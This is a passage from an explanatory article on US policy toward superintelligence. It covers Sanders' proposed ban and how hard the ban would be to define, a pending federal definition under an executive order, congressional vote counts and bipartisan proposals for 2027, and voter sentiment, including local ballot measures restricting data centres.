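| Text accompanying the Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly outperforming all humans at essentially all mental tasks | Nothing yet, by most accounts |

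The bill's definition is close to what many people mean by AGI, so it raises the same questions that an AGI panel would have faced, such as which humans to compare with and what range of abilities counts as broad. A wrong answer would have much more serious consequences under the bill, which would allow up to 20 years in prison and could end a company's right to exist. A developer would need to know before training a model whether it will be illegal. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that regulators would have to determine when improvements across enough abilities become unacceptable. The bill would pause advanced development until a new federal agency, with expert advisers, had set clear rules. The agency might therefore answer some of these questions, and it would then be deciding what counts as intelligence for the entire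 industry.

The executive order also started work on a new federal definition of "super intelligence". Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until late November, to send him a proposal. The order doesn't require anyone to publish the proposal, and it seems not to have appeared by early December. Only Congress could make it law. Since existing laws rely on the current definition of AI, even a change of wording could alter which products those laws cover.

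### What Congress and voters can bind

Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January 2027, when Democrats will control both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and a two-thirds majority in both houses to survive a presidential veto. Trump dislikes anything that might hold the industry back, so a ban would need many Republican votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes emerging bipartisan support for proposals ranging from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence. Members of both parties also back bills that would require developers to manage the risks of their most advanced models. Such a law could turn some of the accord's promises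 into legal duties, but it would still let the companies choose their target.

In an exit poll for the November elections, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This is evidence that many people care about the subject, but the figure combines voters who fear superintelligence with those who fear higher electricity bills, and perhaps some who want AI to move faster.

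Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Unlike anything the companies have offered, these votes on local laws are binding on developers. But the restrictions apply to a data centre whatever its computers are used for, so they may prevent a hospital from getting the computing power to read its scans as well as a company from training a more powerful model.
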